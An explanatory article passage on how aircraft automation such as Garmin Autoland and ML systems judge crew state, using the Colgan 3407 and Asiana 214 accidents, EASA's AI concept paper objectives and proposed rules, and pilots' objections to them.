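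Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 of every 100 crews lose consciousness after a loss of pressure, and that one in five conscious crews leaves Autoland on. Then 10 unconscious crews and 18 conscious ones don't intervene, so a crew that does nothing has a 36% chance of being incapacitated. If pilots learn to trust Autoland and half of all conscious crews leave it on, the chance falls to 10 in 55, or 18%, so a crew's inaction becomes weaker evidence of incapacitation as trust in the system grows.

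Taking over was still the right action. Even if the chance of incapacitation is only 18%, an unnecessary automatic landing closes a runway and sends out fire engines for nothing, while failing to take over from an unconscious crew could kill everyone on board. But the radio message reported incapacitation as a fact, when the takeover was only a precaution. "No response from pilot" would have been accurate and would have given the controller a reason to keep calling the crew.

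Autoland is conventional automation, in which engineers specify the rules for choosing a runway and flying to it. Replacing those rules with a neural network wouldn't have corrected the message, because the network would have had the same readings. ACAS X is similarly limited, as it can't detect whether the pilots have already seen the other aircraft.

### When the crew misunderstands the automation

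The opposite failure occurs when a crew doesn't know what the automation is doing. Dietterich's example is Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept it in level flight by steadily raising the nose. At 131 knots the stall warning shook the control column and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain should have pushed the column forward to regain speed, but he pulled it back, and the aircraft stalled.

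The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause and the crew's failure to monitor their airspeed as a contributing factor, which partly supports Dietterich. But the autopilot was doing what the crew had set it to do, and their instruments showed the falling speed in time for them to act. Pushing the control column forward would probably have let the captain recover, even if he had known little about the autopilot a minute earlier.

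Asiana Airlines flight 214 is a better example. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode he expected to make it descend. It began to climb instead, because the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled speed, but he believed it would still keep the aircraft at its target of 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots before any correction could take effect.

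In the San Francisco accident, the NTSB included the unintended loss of automatic speed control in the probable cause, along with the crew's poor handling of the descent, failure to watch the airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It also blamed the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it. Dietterich wants people to have a good idea of what the system currently believes. The display correctly showed the word "hold", but that wasn't enough because the pilot had learned the wrong rule for what the mode did.

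### What the European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, tries to address both kinds of failure in the second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. The paper isn't law. It shows companies what EASA expects to ask for when they want approval for a system that uses machine learning. The requirements grow with the level of AI, which depends on how the system and its user divide the work:

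| Level | What the system does | One of EASA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds information without changing how the user works | A better display of nearby traffic |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | A proposal for where to divert |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks assigned in advance and reports back | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares its picture of the situation and renegotiates plans and tasks | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
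| 3A | Works independently, but the user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones |
| 3B | Works without a user | A fully autonomous flight |

Three objectives for human factors deal directly with situational awareness. EASA wrote all three for Level 2B.

- HF-01 asks for "the ability to build its own individual situation representation". EASA uses "representation" to avoid attributing awareness to a machine. The term covers the environment, the system and the state of the user, processed so that the system can project what comes next. An applicant has to show that the system can get the relevant data, for long enough, and has enough computing power to process them in time.
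- HF-02 asks for "the ability to reinforce the end-user individual situation awareness". The applicant has to show that the system selects information to suit the phase of flight, the user's requests and the user's current task, and presents it in a suitable form.
- HF-03 asks for "the ability to enable and support a shared situation awareness". The applicant has to ensure that the shared picture reflects the user's own, and that the system can change its picture when the user asks.

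HF-01 goes further than most definitions of a machine's situational awareness because it includes the user's state. But an applicant could provide all the evidence it lists for a system that is usually wrong about its crew. The text refers to an accurate representation but sets no error rate, threshold or test. Good data and a fast processor make accuracy possible, but EASA doesn't ask here for proof that the system achieves it.

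Other parts of the paper do require measurements. Applicants must evaluate a trained model on separate test data, indicate the level of confidence in its output and monitor whether its inputs stay within its design range. These objectives mostly concern the machine-learning component. A component that recognises closed eyes could meet all of them, and the system could still mistake a pilot squinting into the sun for one who had fainted.

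### Testing the guidance against the landing

Suppose a company built a system like Autoland with machine learning and had to meet every human factors objective in the paper. Five of them bear on what went wrong in Colorado:

| Objective | What it would have required there |
|---|---|
| HF-01, situation representation | An estimate of whether the pilots were conscious |
| HF-03, shared awareness | A way for the pilots to correct that estimate |
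| HF-04, cross-checks | A request for the pilots' confirmation, if procedures called for one |
| HF-06, diagnosis of abnormal situations | An explanation of the pressure loss, including its root cause |
| HF-09, changes in who does what | A way for the pilots to take back the radio while the system kept flying |

HF-09 might have helped most, because under it the system should be able to accept a change in the division of tasks during the flight. The operator gives the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of Garmin's emergency systems as one reason the pilots left them on. They could either accept everything Autoland did, including its announcements, or switch it off and fly the aircraft themselves through icy cloud. With a system that met HF-09, a pilot could have kept the automatic landing and told the controller what had happened.

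HF-03 is more worrying in this emergency. A lack of oxygen impairs judgement before it causes unconsciousness, and people often feel fine while impaired. If a pilot reports that he is well and the system changes its picture of the situation at his request, it may be relying on impaired judgement. The *Vincennes* operator who misreported the airliner's descent would also have been a bad source of corrections. It would be safer for the system to record the pilot's report as one more piece of evidence and ask for something an impaired pilot would find difficult, such as entering a four-digit code.

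HF-01 lacks a measure of accuracy, but one would be fairly easy to add. An examiner could simulate a loss of cabin pressure with crews in a simulator, and tell some pilots to act normally, some to sit still and some to play unconscious. The examiner would then compare the system's estimate with what each pilot was doing. If the system made no mistakes in 59 runs with pilots who acted normally or sat still, the examiner could be 95% confident that it wrongly reports incapacitation in less than about 5% of similar cases. Actors don't behave exactly like people short of oxygen, so the results would be more reliable for the pilots who sat still than for those who played unconscious.

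None of these objectives would have applied to Autoland, because the 2024 paper covers only machine learning and stops at Level 2. Autoland's level would also depend on whether the pilots were alert, which the system got wrong. It resembles EASA's Level 3A when two alert pilots can switch it off, but is effectively Level 3B when everyone on board is unconscious.

EASA also says it will at first accept no machine learning in the parts of a system that need the two highest levels of design assurance, which apply where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. Software that lands an aircraft with an unconscious crew would almost certainly need one of those levels, which would rule out a learned version at first.

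### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems and set out general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. EASA's plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases this work on the 2024 concept paper, so weaknesses in the paper could carry over into the rules. The plan also lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling.

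The general specifications still have to be connected to those existing regulations. EASA planned a second proposal for this in 2026 (AIN, 2025). In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward requirements for each domain.

On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It would therefore come much closer to covering a system like Autoland. It also considers operations in which the user is remote or absent, so the system has even less evidence about the person it depends on.

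In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and unusual conditions. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An examiner could use these questions to ask how often a system misjudges its crew, but they include no standard for an acceptable answer.

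### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers "black box" systems unsuitable because nobody can trace how they reach a decision.

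In the same article, EASA says it classifies systems by how much authority they have, limits how critical their functions can be at first, and does not allow a system to keep learning in service. A company can instead retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled process. EASA also requires explanations that let operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

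These limits make the pilots' fears less urgent but don't settle the disagreement. At Level 2, a system makes some decisions and takes some actions automatically under human oversight, and the association objects to that. Its position is also hard to apply to the kind of emergency Autoland was built for. If the only pilot is unconscious, someone or something else has to decide where to land. The association could reply that a human made the decision in advance by installing the system, but this greatly stretches the meaning of "sole decision-making authority".

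The dispute may not affect cockpits soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. If he is right, the three objectives on situational awareness will not apply to anyone for almost a decade, which leaves time to add a measure of accuracy. But a simpler system can also be wrong about its crew, as Autoland was, and the objectives for Level 2B will not correct that.

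The association's demands about data may be the hardest to reconcile with the guidance. It wants protection against the commercial or punitive use of data that pilots generate, and says that any use needs their collective consent. EASA's comments cover data quality and traceability, bias and personal information, but not consent or the payment that the association also wants. Yet a system can't represent the state of its user without observing the user. The concept paper suggests detecting stress in a pilot's voice to recognise hurried decisions. A microphone or camera that could have shown that the King Air's pilots were awake could also record a pilot dozing off on a quiet night flight. Pilots are unlikely to accept such a device until they know who will have access to the recordings.
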